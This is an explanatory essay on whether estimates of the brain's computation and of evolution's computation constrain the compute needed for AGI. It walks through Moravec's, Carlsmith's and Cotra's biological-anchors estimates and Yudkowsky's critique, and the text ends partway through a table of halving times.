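# Do estimates of the computing done by brains and evolution constrain what AGI requires?

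## What are the brain and evolution estimates, and how could they constrain AGI?

Some forecasters of artificial intelligence estimate how much computation a human brain performs, or how much evolution used to produce one, and infer how much people will need to build a machine of comparable ability. The roboticist Hans Moravec published such an estimate in his book *Mind Children* (1988). Ajeya Cotra built a far more elaborate model on the same idea in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation now called Coefficient Giving. For the brain estimate, she drew on her colleague Joseph Carlsmith's investigation, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, rejected the whole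 approach in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021).

Yudkowsky writes about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with general ability at the human level or above, while Cotra writes about transformative AI, meaning AI with an economic effect on the scale of the industrial revolution. Their disagreement does not depend on this difference. Cotra uses six biological quantities, or "biological anchors", as starting points and distributes probability around them. Yudkowsky argues that the computation required depends on what people know about building minds, that it falls as they learn more, and that the amount required at any date cannot be determined from biology.

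### Running a mind and producing one

Computing is measured here in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One FLOP is an addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP measures the total amount of computing, and FLOP/s measures the rate per second. The estimates are so large and so rough that people compare them by orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. For scale, Carlsmith puts the V100, a roughly $10,000 chip, at about 10^14 FLOP/s and the Fugaku supercomputer, a billion-dollar project, at about 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

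A modern AI system is usually a neural network, a program with a very large number of adjustable values called parameters. Engineers train it by running it on many examples and slightly adjusting the parameters each time. Training compute is the total FLOP this takes. Inference compute is the FLOP used each time the trained model runs, and it is far smaller. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image classifier that takes about 10^10 FLOP to label one picture and took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as much.

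An estimate of the brain's FLOP/s therefore bears most directly on inference, because it suggests how fast a trained machine might have to compute. Estimating training compute from it requires further assumptions about how much experience the machine must have, and Cotra's report consists largely of such assumptions. An estimate of evolution's computation is already a total, so it is most naturally compared with training compute.

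### Counting the brain's operations

In the early 1970s, Moravec was programming a computer to see in stereo and found his laboratory's mainframe far too slow even for that. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI, thought existing machines were fast enough and that the field needed theoretical advances on the scale of Newton's and Einstein's. Moravec (2004) recalls in *Robot Predictions Evolution* that he tried instead to estimate how much more computing power was needed.

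In *Power and Presence*, a chapter of his book *Robot*, Moravec (1998) estimates how much computing it would take to match the retina. He chose the retina because neuroscientists understood it better than any other large circuit in the nervous system, and because robot-vision programs already did something similar. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each signalling an edge or a movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina processes about ten images a second. A vision program needs about 100 instructions to detect one edge or movement. Multiplying the three numbers gives 10^9 instructions per second.

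The last step is to scale up from the retina to the whole brain, and the result depends on the measure used. In 1988 Moravec scaled by number of neurons, which made the brain equivalent to about 10,000 retinas and gave 10^13 operations per second. For the later book he scaled by volume, reasoning that neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The ratio by volume is about 100,000, which raised the estimate to 10^14 even though the figure for the retina stayed the same.

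Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, based his 1999 estimate on the connections between neurons. He assumed 10^11 neurons with a thousand connections each and 200 calculations per second at every connection, for a total of 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. The 200 is the weak input. Yudkowsky remarks that 200 spikes a second is about the maximum for a typical neuron, and that most neurons at any moment fire far more slowly. Cotra, citing Carlsmith, has each synapse (the junction through which one neuron signals to another) receiving a spike between 0.1 and 2 times a second. With those rates, Kurzweil's calculation gives 10^13 to 2 × 10^14 per second, which agrees with Moravec's estimate from the retina. The agreement is mildly encouraging, but both methods use inputs so uncertain that it could be a coincidence.

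Carlsmith consulted more than thirty experts and sorted the possible approaches into four. Kurzweil's calculation is an example of what Carlsmith calls the mechanistic method, which identifies the processes in the brain that matter to what it can do and counts the FLOP/s needed to model them. With 10^14 to 10^15 synapses and the firing rates above, between 10^13 and 2 × 10^15 spikes cross synapses every second. At one FLOP per spike, modeling them takes the same number of FLOP/s. Carlsmith finds a range of 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible. The top of that range allows about fifty FLOP per spike at the highest spike rate.

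Moravec's retina estimate uses the functional method, which takes the computing a machine needs to do the job of one part of the brain and scales it up to the whole brain. Carlsmith gives this method less weight because the machine's programs may not do everything the retina does, the retina may be unlike the rest of the brain, and some recent neural-network models of retinal cells suggest higher estimates.

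The limit method derives an upper bound from physics. By Landauer's principle, any device must give off a minimum amount of energy when it erases a bit of information, and the brain runs on about 20 watts. The neuroscientist Anders Sandberg divided that power by the minimum energy per bit and got a ceiling of about 10^22 irreversible operations per second. The ceiling in FLOP/s should be lower, since one FLOP consists of many simpler logical operations. Carlsmith does not consider the argument conclusive, but he thinks matching the brain is unlikely to require more computing than such limits allow.

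He mentions the communication method only briefly. The research group AI Impacts estimated how much signalling the brain's network carries, then converted this to 10^16 to 3 × 10^17 FLOP/s using the ratio of signalling to arithmetic in a handful of computers.

Carlsmith concludes that, given the right software, 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not enough to perform tasks as well as a human brain. He sees a less than 10% chance that more than 10^21 FLOP/s is needed. Cotra's central estimate for the brain is also about 10^15 FLOP/s, but she assumes a transformative model would need ten times as much because AI designs in 2020 seemed to her somewhat cruder than the brain's.

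That conclusion is only about how much computing would be enough. Carlsmith compares himself to someone who wants to build a bridge and has only one existing bridge to study. By counting its bricks, that person can learn how many would be enough, but little about how few a cleverer builder could use. Carlsmith also assumes that the machine has adequate memory and internal communication, which may not be true in practice. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, could not store the 10,000 terabytes of synaptic strengths and had to regenerate the simulated anatomy at every time step.

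### Why the figures lie so far apart

Published estimates range much more widely than 10^13 to 10^17. Carlsmith's survey includes estimates based on simple synapse counts, which start at 10^12, a figure of 10^21 that counts proteins as processors, and one of 4 × 10^29 FLOP/s for a real-time molecular simulation of the brain. In 2008, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated the computing needed to simulate a brain at different levels of detail, from 10^15 FLOP/s for a coarse model of neural populations to 10^43 for the random behaviour of single molecules.

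Much of this variation arises because the estimates are for different tasks. Copying a particular brain faithfully may require modeling its chemistry, but a machine that only has to do what brains do can omit any chemistry that doesn't affect the output. In a 2005 book, Kurzweil gave estimates for both tasks. He got about 10^14 from work on how the auditory system locates sounds, and an upper limit of 10^19 for simulating a personality, assuming a thousand calculations for every spike at a synapse. The units also vary. Some estimates are in bits or "calculations", and there is no agreed way to convert these to FLOP.

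The remaining obstacle is ignorance of neuroscience, which more computing power does not fix. The roundworm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have had a map of their connections since 1986, yet when Carlsmith wrote, no simulation behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. With so little known, an expert's estimate depends heavily on where they place the burden of proof. Some of the experts Carlsmith interviewed started from simple models that had worked and asked for evidence that more detail was necessary. Others started from the full complexity of the cell and asked for evidence that any of it could safely be left out. Carlsmith leans towards the first group, and he warns that his choice of interviewees may have favoured low numbers.

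The molecular figures matter less for AGI than their size suggests, because they would be relevant only if a machine had to reproduce the brain's chemistry to think, and hardly anyone defends that view. The remaining uncertainty runs from about 10^13 to 10^17, perhaps with a small chance of values up to 10^21. Even without those higher values, the range spans four orders of magnitude, which is large.

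### What evolution spent

The second kind of estimate asks what it cost to arrive at a brain. One adds up the operations performed by every nervous system that lived before modern humans, treating natural selection as a search that had to run all those creatures in order to find us. Yudkowsky remembers somebody on the internet doing this sum in about 2006 and getting 10^43 operations, though he admits to having forgotten the exact figure beyond "10^40-something". (The match with the figure for single molecules is an accident. That one is a rate per second.)

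A brain that runs at 10^15 FLOP/s for thirty years, or about a billion seconds, performs 10^24 FLOP. The evolution estimate of 10^43 FLOP, if it is right, is nineteen orders of magnitude larger. Spread over the several hundred million years in which animals have had nervous systems, it averages a few times 10^26 FLOP/s, equivalent to several hundred billion human brains running at once. Any such total depends on guesses about how many animals there were and how much computing went on in each, so it is even more uncertain than the estimate for the human brain.

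In Yudkowsky's telling, the person with this number concluded that AGI was a long way off. Moravec's number had encouraged the opposite expectation.

### Moravec's forecast

Moravec turned the brain estimate of 10^13 operations per second into a date by extending the historical curve of computing power per dollar until it reached that figure. One attraction of this method, which an imaginary Moravec points out in Yudkowsky's dialogue essay, is that when hardware improves exponentially, being wrong by a factor of a thousand shifts the date by only about ten years.

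That character also announces in 1988 that strong AI will arrive "in 2010 or thereabouts", and readers of the essay disputed whether the real Moravec had said this. The pseudonymous writer Gwern objected that Moravec had forecast only when cheap hardware of human-level power would exist, and had treated it as something researchers needed before the work could properly begin. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec might have revised his dates between 1988 and 1998, once the earlier ones had begun to look bad. The AI researcher Paul Christiano thought the attribution uncharitable. He traced it to a passage in which Moravec predicted that the necessary computer would be available as a $10 million supercomputer before 2010 and as a $1,000 personal computer by 2030. Christiano thought Moravec expected AI to have dramatic effects sometime between those years, with wide error bars. Another commenter cited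 a heading in *Mind Children*, "Human equivalence in 40 years", which means 2028.

Moravec's own writings favour his defenders. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalls predicting in *Mind Children* that $10,000 personal computers would reach humanlike performance in forty years. An author's memory of his own predictions may be unreliable, but this one agrees with the 1988 heading. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he expected a thousandfold gain in computing power over the next decade to make possible machines with the senses and movement of a reptile. He probably would not have written this if he thought human-level AI was due nine years after that. Yudkowsky's version is closest to Moravec's essays from before *Mind Children*, in which, by his own account, he predicted human competence in multimillion-dollar computers within twenty years.

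So 2010 is a poor example of a failed forecast, and 2028 has not arrived. But Yudkowsky was mainly criticizing the inference from hardware to AI, and Moravec did make it. "The arrival of intelligent machines is paced by the growth of computing power," he wrote in *Power and Presence*. According to the abstract of *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), AI improves at the pace at which researchers get access to faster machines. This also explains why he dated AI by when personal computers would reach the required computing power, and not by when the first supercomputer would, since AI researchers can't make progress with a machine they can't use.

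His figure covered only running a mind, not training one. That omission looks glaring now, but as Yudkowsky says in defence of it, AI in 1988 mostly meant writing a program and running it, and nobody could have known that AIs would normally be made through a separate, enormous training phase.

### Four meanings of "constrain"

People who argue over whether biological estimates constrain AGI often have different relationships in mind between those estimates and the compute AGI requires. Let R be the compute required with the methods available at some date, and let B be a biological estimate in the same unit.

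B would be a lower bound on R if the brain, or evolution, were already about as efficient as possible. Carlsmith says his estimate shouldn't be read this way, because the number of bricks in one bridge doesn't tell us the fewest bricks a bridge needs. He also reports Christiano's view that, for at least some tasks, the brain devotes most of its resources to methods that are close to the most efficient possible. If so, the brain estimate would be near the minimum.

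The upper-bound claim is that R does not exceed B. The brain produces general intelligence at rate B, so that rate should suffice for a machine with the right software. Few people would call this certain, and the usual version is a soft upper bound, in which the probability that R is at most B is high, say 90%, but less than one. It matters whether R refers to inference or to training, because a ceiling of 10^15 FLOP/s on running a mind does not limit the computation needed to find the software.

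A forecaster who centres a probability distribution on B claims that R is about as likely to fall above B as below it. Cotra makes this kind of claim for inference when she centres her estimate on ten times the brain's rate. The claim needs a reason to expect errors in both directions to be equally likely, and an existence proof is not such a reason. The same number also cannot be both the median and a soft upper bound, because the probability that R falls below it cannot be both 50% and 90%.

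The most modest claim is that B is at least weak evidence about R. Someone who had no idea whether AGI needs 10^12 or 10^30 FLOP/s might reasonably shift towards the lower end on learning that a brain uses about 10^15. How far to shift depends on how closely one expects the computing needs of brains and machines to be related. Yudkowsky expects almost no connection. When the Moravec in his imagined dialogue objects that the calculation is surely not "zero evidence", Yudkowsky replies that the number is so bad that one should throw it out and start over.

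## How does the biological anchors report turn biology into a distribution over training compute?

Cotra estimates the 2020 training requirement, which is the training compute a well-funded team would need to build a transformative model with methods it could devise within about two to five years of 2020. For each of six biological anchors, she works out a probability distribution for the requirement, assuming that anchor is right. She then combines the six distributions, weighting each by how plausible she finds its anchor.

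Three of the anchors start from the brain's FLOP/s and differ only in how long the model must act before it gets useful feedback. Cotra calls these the neural network anchors and gives them a combined 65% of the probability. The others start from the size of the human genome, the computation in one human lifetime, and the computation in all of animal evolution.

### From the brain's speed to a training total

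For the neural network anchors and the genome anchor, Cotra uses this formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^a

F is the number of FLOP the model performs per subjective second, which is the time the model takes to process as much data as a human takes in during one real second. For example, people read three or four words a second, so a language model's subjective second is the time it takes to process three or four words, however fast its chips run. The example is Cotra's, and the research group Epoch AI repeats it in a 2022 summary of the report.

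H is the effective horizon length, the number of subjective seconds of experience needed to get one useful learning signal, or data point. K × P^a is the number of data points that training requires, where P is the number of parameters and K and a are constants that researchers estimate by training networks of different sizes. Doubling the parameters doubles the data needed if a is 1 and raises it by about 74% if a is 0.8. The formula multiplies FLOP per second by seconds per data point by data points.

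As a small example, Cotra estimates the cost of training a model that picks up an unfamiliar video game as quickly as a person does. She supposes the model must be larger than a bee's brain but could be smaller than a mouse's, with 10^11 FLOP per subjective second and 3 × 10^9 parameters. A person needs hours to learn a game, so she sets H at one hour, or 3,600 seconds. With K = 1,700 and a = 0.8, training takes about 6.5 × 10^10 data points and 2 × 10^25 FLOP. (Her printed calculation has 10^11 where the parameter count should be, but the answer fits 3 × 10^9.) At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, a price she considers optimistic for 2020, that comes to $200 million. She is not surprised that nobody had spent that much on such a model.

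A transformative model needs much larger inputs. Cotra sets F at about 10^16, ten times her central estimate for the brain. She told Filan (2021), in the podcast interview *Forecasting Transformative AI*, that this factor of ten combines two opposing adjustments. A transformative model need not do everything a brain does, which might lower the requirement by one order of magnitude, but human designs tend to be a couple of orders of magnitude worse than evolved ones. An eye has finer resolution than a camera and takes less energy to make. Solar panels convert sunlight more efficiently than leaves do, but they cost far more to manufacture. The comparison depends on what one measures, so the factor of ten is a highly uncertain judgement.

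Cotra estimates the number of parameters from F by looking at existing networks, which typically perform between 1 and 100 FLOP per parameter each time they process an input. She thinks a transformative model would have to process an input between 0.1 and 10 times per subjective second, because synapses fire at roughly that rate, people speak about 2.5 words a second, and even fighter pilots take a tenth of a second to react. Each parameter then accounts for between 0.1 and 1,000 FLOP per second, so a model with an F of 10^16 has between 10^13 and 10^17 parameters. Cotra settles on about 30 FLOP per parameter per second, towards the high end, because designers would try to limit the number of parameters so that the model needs less data. That gives about 3 × 10^14 parameters.

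The data requirement for a model this large is an extrapolation from much smaller models. Cotra told Filan that her central estimate came mainly from a 2020 study by Jared Kaplan and colleagues, who trained language models with between 100,000 and a billion parameters. OpenAI's GPT-3 had since followed the same pattern up to 175 billion parameters. Her transformative model would be about 1,700 times larger than GPT-3.

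For the short-horizon anchor, H lies between 1 and 1,000 seconds, with every factor of ten in that range equally likely, so its median is about 32 seconds. Cotra reports a median training requirement of about 10^31 FLOP. Dividing that by 10^16 FLOP per second and 32 seconds per data point gives 3 × 10^13 data points, or one for every ten parameters.

Trying to reproduce that figure with the constants from the video-game example gives about 6.5 × 10^14 data points and 2 × 10^32 FLOP, twenty times too much. This may partly be because Cotra's medians come from simulated distributions, and the median of a product of skewed inputs can differ from the product of their medians. The constants in the example also may not be the medians of the distributions she used for K and a. A factor of twenty matters little when the inputs are this uncertain, but it is a reason not to treat the report's exponents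 as precise.

### How long before the model learns whether it did well

The medium-horizon anchor uses the same F, P, K and a, but H lies between 1,000 and 1,000,000 seconds (17 minutes to about 12 days), with a median of 8.8 hours. The median requirement rises to 3 × 10^34 FLOP. For the long-horizon anchor, H has a median of about a year and a maximum of 10^9 seconds (32 years), and the requirement rises to 10^38 FLOP. Cotra gives the minimum H for this anchor as 8.8 hours, which looks like a mistake. She says each range covers three orders of magnitude, which would put the minimum at 10^6 seconds, or about 12 days. A range starting at 8.8 hours would also have a median of about two months, not a year.

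Differences in H alone make the requirement vary by seven orders of magnitude across the three anchors. Cotra calls H her biggest source of uncertainty.

In the interview with Filan, she gave examples of what a data point could be. For a language model, it could be one predicted word, since feedback on each prediction is immediate. For a program that plays StarCraft, a strategy video game, it could be a ten-minute game, since the feedback is whether the program won. For a student, it could be an hour's work on a mathematics problem before checking the answer in the back of the book. For natural selection, it is an animal's life, since the only result that counts is whether the animal reproduced.

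Cotra's case for long horizons begins with how inefficiently machines learn. Professional StarCraft players train for a few years, but DeepMind's AlphaStar trained on 400,000 subjective years of play. GPT-3 was trained on the equivalent of about 3,000 years of reading and was still much less useful than a person in nearly all language-based jobs. Cotra thinks a transformative model would have to learn unfamiliar work, or a new field of science, about as efficiently as people do. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting parameters, had not become dramatically more data-efficient in decades of use. She therefore expects researchers to use it to train a model that has its own, better way of learning, which is called meta-learning.

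Animals seem to have such an ability, and Cotra's best guess is that evolution improved it. Natural selection could favor better learners only through how their lives turned out, which took months or years. If engineers must also wait that long to tell which of two slightly different models learns better, H is months or years. Cotra imagines training a population of models that compete and cooperate in simulated worlds, with each episode lasting several subjective years.

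The argument fails if engineers can get the same information sooner, and Cotra describes several ways they might. People could reward each step according to whether it is likely to help later, as parents do when they praise a child for brushing its teeth. Engineers could train a model on short steps of reasoning and chain them together. Skills learned on short problems may carry over to long ones, as the rules of arithmetic do. Or the behaviour that takes long experience to learn may be simple enough that the model needs few long examples. OpenAI's system for the video game Dota learned with a horizon of about two minutes, although a typical match lasts about twenty. It won largely because its superb fast combat made up for mediocre strategy.

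Cotra expected that short-horizon training, with methods much like those of 2020, could produce models that automate or greatly speed up more than 5% of the work that people are paid to do. Her example is a language model that learns to predict what customer-service staff would reply. It is harder to say whether such training could produce a transformative model, and people disagree about it.

The report uses a toy model to show how strongly the effective horizon depends on the mix of skills being trained. Suppose some fraction q of the training data teaches skills with one-second horizons, the same fraction of the remainder teaches skills with ten-second horizons, and so on up to a billion seconds. If q is 0.8, the effective horizon for the whole training run is 15 minutes. If q is 0.2, it is 4.4 years, about 150,000 times as long. Nobody knows what q is for a transformative task, or whether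 the data would divide up this way.

According to Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, the technical reviewers found this the most contentious part of the analysis. In *Forecasting transformative AI*, he sides with those who think Cotra's horizons are too long. He points out that a model that has practised writing a good next sentence could write an essay one sentence at a time, without ever training on whole essays.

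*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* later examined the claim that data requirements grow in proportion to H and found the empirical evidence inconclusive. It also warned that applying the claim naively gives poor estimates for long tasks, because a model can first learn from other or easier tasks and then need much less training on the long one. On the exponent a, it reported that the most careful measurement for language, from DeepMind's Chinchilla project, gave 1 rather than about 0.8. That would raise Cotra's requirement modestly, multiplying the data needed for a transformative model by about four if both exponents agree on the data needed at GPT-3's size. A wrong guess about H could change the answer by a factor of a million.

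### A genome's worth of parameters

Evolution searched among genomes, which are compact descriptions of how to grow a brain, rather than setting the strength of every connection. For the genome anchor, Cotra therefore sets P to the size of the human genome in bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8 (750 megabytes). She keeps F at 10^16 and lets H run from one year to 32 years, since the process resembles selection among living animals. The median requirement is 3 × 10^33 FLOP. That is below the medium-horizon figure, even though the horizon is thousands of times longer, because the model has 400,000 times fewer parameters to fit.

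Taken literally, the anchor requires engineers to design a network in which each parameter governs more than ten million FLOP per second. Cotra doubts they could do this within a few years of 2020. If such a design were easy to find, researchers would already be using it for games and language, because it would save so much computing. Even if they found it, gradient descent might not be able to search the possible parameter values effectively.

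Cotra finds another interpretation more plausible, in which the network could be of ordinary size and the genome indicates only how much of its training must have a long horizon. The rest of the training would take little compute. But the video-game example is evidence against both interpretations. A mouse's genome is about as large as a human's, so by this reasoning a model that quickly learns new games should cost only two or three million dollars to train. Researchers had tried meta-learning without getting anything that impressive. Cotra gives the genome anchor a weight of 10%.

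### One lifetime of learning

The lifetime anchor starts from the 10^24 FLOP that a brain performs in its first billion seconds, or 32 years. Every competent adult shows that some learning process can get from infancy to expertise with that much computation, but engineers don't have the learning process that a baby starts with.

Cotra raises the total a thousandfold, to 10^27, and admits that the size of the adjustment is somewhat arbitrary. One reason for raising it is that existing models required far more experience than a human gets in a lifetime. Another is that babies may be born with a rough grasp of faces, physical objects and language that a machine would first have to acquire. Paul Christiano, who advised on the report, had also found that human inventions tend to be one to three orders of magnitude worse than their natural counterparts in the energy they use, but three to five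 worse in what they cost to make. The second comparison is more relevant because training a model is more like making an object than running one. Cotra then spreads the distribution widely, with a long tail towards higher values.

She sees two ways the anchor could be right. A transformative model might be thousands of times smaller than a brain and learn from feedback every few seconds, which would require engineers to have far outdone natural selection. Or a brain-sized model might learn from vastly less data than any network before it. Some people told her that a well-chosen curriculum could make this possible, because the model would learn the basics quickly and then direct its own learning. She told Filan that she had listened to these arguments and did not believe them, and she gives the anchor a weight of 5%.

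### All the nervous systems that ever lived

To estimate what evolution spent, Cotra multiplies the time since the first neurons by the computation going on in animals at an average moment. Neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago, which she rounds to 10^16 seconds (it is closer to 2 × 10^16). For the average moment she uses nematodes, a group of tiny worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive now. The species *C. elegans* has about 7,500 synapses, which suggests roughly 10^4 FLOP/s per worm. The sum is then:

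10^21 worms × 10^4 FLOP/s × 10^16 seconds = 10^41 FLOP

Including large brains hardly changes the total. Seven billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each add up to 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, slightly less than the worms' 10^25, and there were no people for almost all of the period. The total therefore depends on how many worms there were and what counts as one FLOP in a worm, and Cotra says she did not investigate either thoroughly. Her total is a hundred times lower than the one Yudkowsky remembers from about 2006.

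Cotra thinks engineers could do better than evolution, because population sizes depended on how much food there was, not on how many animals a search for intelligence needed, and because an animal's survival is a very noisy test of its brain. She nevertheless leaves the median at 10^41 FLOP. She calls this "an easy fudge" to make up for not having counted whatever came before true neurons, or the compute needed to simulate the DNA of creatures with hardly any nervous system. The distribution has a long tail towards lower values, in case much less compute would be enough.

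The sum also omits the compute needed to simulate the environment in which the animals lived. *A concern about the evolutionary anchor of Ajeya Cotra's*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this omission is less reasonable here than for the other anchors. A language model or a game-playing program can train in much the same environments as today's systems, so the environment probably adds little compute, but repeating evolution might require a far richer one.

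### What a company could already have bought

Before combining the distributions, Cotra lowers the probability of small compute requirements on economic grounds. AlphaStar used about 10^23 FLOP and cost around $1 million. If so little were enough for a transformative model, she argues, some company would have built one, or at least something of enormous commercial value. She sets the probability of a requirement below 10^23 FLOP to zero. Her discount gradually weakens between 10^23 and 10^27 FLOP, and she applies none above that.

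This discount cuts about 30% of the probability from the lifetime anchor, 10% from the short-horizon anchor and less than 5% from each of the others. The median for the lifetime anchor moves from 10^27 to 10^28. Cotra told Filan that people who expect transformative AI within about five years dislike this step because it comes close to ruling out their view in advance. Their objection has some merit. The 2020 requirement allows a team several years to devise better methods, so the absence of a transformative model in 2020 is only indirect evidence about what such a team would need. Still, the discount is hard to reject entirely, because thousands of organisations could have afforded the computing if only a million dollars' worth were required.

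### The weights and the remaining 10%

| Anchor | Biological starting point | Median requirement (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Brain's computation to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain's FLOP/s | 10^31 | 20% |
| Genome | Brain's FLOP/s and bytes in the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain's FLOP/s | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain's FLOP/s | 10^38 | 15% |
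| Evolution | Computation in all nervous systems | 10^41 | 10% |
| None of these | None | Higher than the evolution anchor suggests | 10% |

Cotra sets the weights partly by starting with the anchor that requires the most compute and working down. She thinks there is a 90% chance that the compute given by the evolution anchor, or less, would be enough, and an 80% chance for the long-horizon anchor, though she could understand someone putting the second figure at one third. She calls the long-horizon anchor a "naive default" because it assumes an ordinary network, ordinary growth in data requirements and no clever way to shorten the feedback. It implies that the models of 2020 should have been substantially less capable than mice and somewhat more capable than bees, which did not seem obviously wrong to her.

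Cotra gives the medium-horizon anchor the most weight because she expects some but not all of the shortcuts to work. If the natural horizon for learning to learn is several months, she finds it more plausible that engineers could shorten it by a factor of a few hundred than several hundred thousand.

The last 10% is the probability that no anchor is high enough. Cotra considers 25% defensible but cannot see how anyone would justify 50%. Machines had learned to recognise objects and control movement with a minute fraction of the computation evolution used to produce those abilities. AlphaStar's training run used less computation than evolution did in one second. That comparison is suggestive, but animals evolved many abilities that AlphaStar lacks, so it does not show that a machine could acquire all of them with a similarly small fraction of the computation.

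The 10% also includes a case that has little to do with the quantity of computing. *Biological Anchors external review by Jennifer Lin* argues that nobody knows how to specify a set of possible designs that both contains one capable of reaching AGI and is small or orderly enough to search efficiently. Without that knowledge, a team could not succeed with any affordable amount of computing. Cotra has no estimate of how much this case would require. She represents it with an arbitrary hump on the chart and, when calculating dates, assumes that in this case transformative AI does not arrive this century.

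Epoch AI's summary gives different numbers. It puts 15% on short horizons and 20% on long ones, with medians of 10^32 and 10^37, though all the weights still sum to 90%.

### Which judgements move the result

Cotra told Filan that the mixture spans about 22 orders of magnitude. It applies to the methods available around 2020, and for later years she shifts it downwards using an assumed halving time for the compute required.

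In the table, the three anchors with the lowest compute estimates have 35% of the weight, and adding the medium-horizon anchor brings the total to 65%. The overall median must therefore be near 3 × 10^34 FLOP, though this is only approximate because the distributions overlap.

When Cotra gave every anchor the same weight, the median hardly changed. Judging by the table, this is probably because, with 15% on each, the three anchors requiring the least compute would have 45% and the medium-horizon anchor would bring the total to 60%, so the median would still fall within that anchor. She got a similar result when she kept only the neural network anchors and weighted them equally. This stability is only limited reassurance, because the medium-horizon anchor is in the middle of the list, and spreading the weight evenly tends to leave the median there. People who disagree with Cotra usually want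 to move the weight to one end. Somebody convinced that learning to predict what comes next accounts for most of the compute would put nearly all the weight on the short-horizon anchor and get a median of about 10^31, some three thousand times lower than hers. Somebody who thought that nothing less than evolution's compute would work would get 10^41 or more.

The low end of the distribution is more sensitive to the anchor weights than the median is. Equal weights would triple the probability on the lifetime anchor, and Cotra acknowledged to Filan that this makes a large difference to the chance of transformative AI within five or ten years. That near-term chance mattered most to Open Philanthropy, but it depends least on biology, since it rests on Cotra's distrust of the lifetime anchor and her argument about what companies would already have built if that anchor were right.

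Cotra considers the brain's FLOP/s the most important input. In the neural network anchors, if the brain's true rate is ten times her estimate, F and P are both ten times larger. With a at 0.8, the larger P raises the data requirement by a factor of about 6, so the training requirement rises by a factor of about 63. The range that Carlsmith finds plausible, 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s, therefore becomes a range of about seven orders of magnitude in training compute, before any uncertainty about H. A tenfold error in the brain's rate changes the lifetime and genome anchors only tenfold, because neither uses that rate to calculate how much data the model needs.

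## How does the report allow for better algorithms?

Cotra and Yudkowsky agree that the compute needed to build a given kind of AI falls as people learn better methods, so a compute requirement means little without a date. Cotra's six-anchor distribution is for 2020, and she lowers it for later years at an assumed rate.

### What the 2020 requirement means

Even with unlimited computing, nobody in 2020 could have produced a transformative model overnight, because researchers need time to work out how to use so much of it. Cotra wanted a definition of the compute needed in a given year that allows for this time and still makes sense of the idea that the amount falls from year to year. She restated her definition in a comment under *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, after a reader asked how her halving rate fits Yudkowsky's examples from the history of AI.

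The technical difficulty of a task in a given year is the amount of money a team of good researchers would need to spend on computing, data and low-skilled labour to accomplish it, using the best plan they can devise. The team is about as large as the one that built DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo, and it works on nothing else for two to five years. It can buy as much as it can pay for at that year's prices, even if that means more computers than exist in the world. The compute requirement is the amount of computing the team would buy under that plan.

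The 2020 requirement has to assume an unlimited supply of computation, because nobody could have paid for that much. At 10^17 FLOP per dollar, the optimistic 2020 price from the video-game example, the medium-horizon anchor's 3 × 10^34 FLOP would cost $300 quadrillion, hundreds of times the world's total wealth. The requirement is therefore only a measure of how good people's methods were in 2020.

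Cotra calls the definition "convoluted" and says it was the best she could manage after about ten hours of thought. Oddly, the best plan under this definition is the one that costs the fewest dollars, which need not be the one that uses the least computing. Suppose one plan needs 10^33 FLOP and a lot of expensive human feedback, while another needs 10^34 FLOP and no feedback. If computing becomes much cheaper, the second plan may come to cost less than the first, and the compute requirement would then rise tenfold even though no knowledge had been lost. The requirement therefore depends on prices as well as knowledge, though this probably matters little next to the other uncertainties.

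Summaries of the report can easily leave out its allowance for research. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs*, which compares the report's assumptions with forecasts from a tournament, describes the 2020 requirement as the compute needed with machine-learning architectures available in 2020. That is stricter than Cotra's definition, which counts a new architecture if the imaginary team could invent it by 2023. Applying a yearly discount as well does not count the same progress twice, because the research period moves with the date. The requirement for 2030 lets the team work until some time between 2032 and 2035.

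### Whether later computing converts into 2020 computing

A falling requirement can also be described as each FLOP doing more. If better methods let one FLOP in 2035 do what would have taken a hundred in 2020, then 10^32 FLOP in 2035 is equivalent to 10^34 FLOP in 2020, a measure called "effective compute". Mark Xu described the model this way in a comment on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* and said that the conversion rate should improve fairly smoothly.

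Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that the conversion always makes sense. If the methods of 2020 gain almost nothing beyond a certain scale, they would need an astronomical amount of computing to match a later method, and perhaps no amount would be enough. She also asked how to measure the relevant ability, since real-world competence has no equivalent of a chess rating.

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, replied that she was combining two questions, what the 2020 requirement means and how large it is. He referred her to Cotra's report and one of his own posts for the meaning. He thought 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough to build transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, and said Cotra put the chance of that at 50%.

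Kokotajlo is right that the definition makes sense even if the requirement turns out to be enormous. But Kosoy's doubt still applies to the discount, because researchers can measure a conversion rate only on tasks that the older method can also do. Applying that rate to a task the older method has never done assumes that the gain will be similar.

### The assumed rates and their evidence

In Part 4, Cotra gives each anchor its own halving time and a limit on total improvement. The last column of the table below shows when each requirement would reach its limit if it kept halving at the same rate until then.

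| Anchor | Halving time | Limit on total gain | Median in 2100 (FLOP) | Limit reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 3.5 years | 100-fold | 10^26 | 2043 |
| Short horizon | 3 years | 100-fold | 3 × 10^29 | 2040 |
| Genome | 3 years | 1,000-fold | 3 × 10^30 | 2050 |
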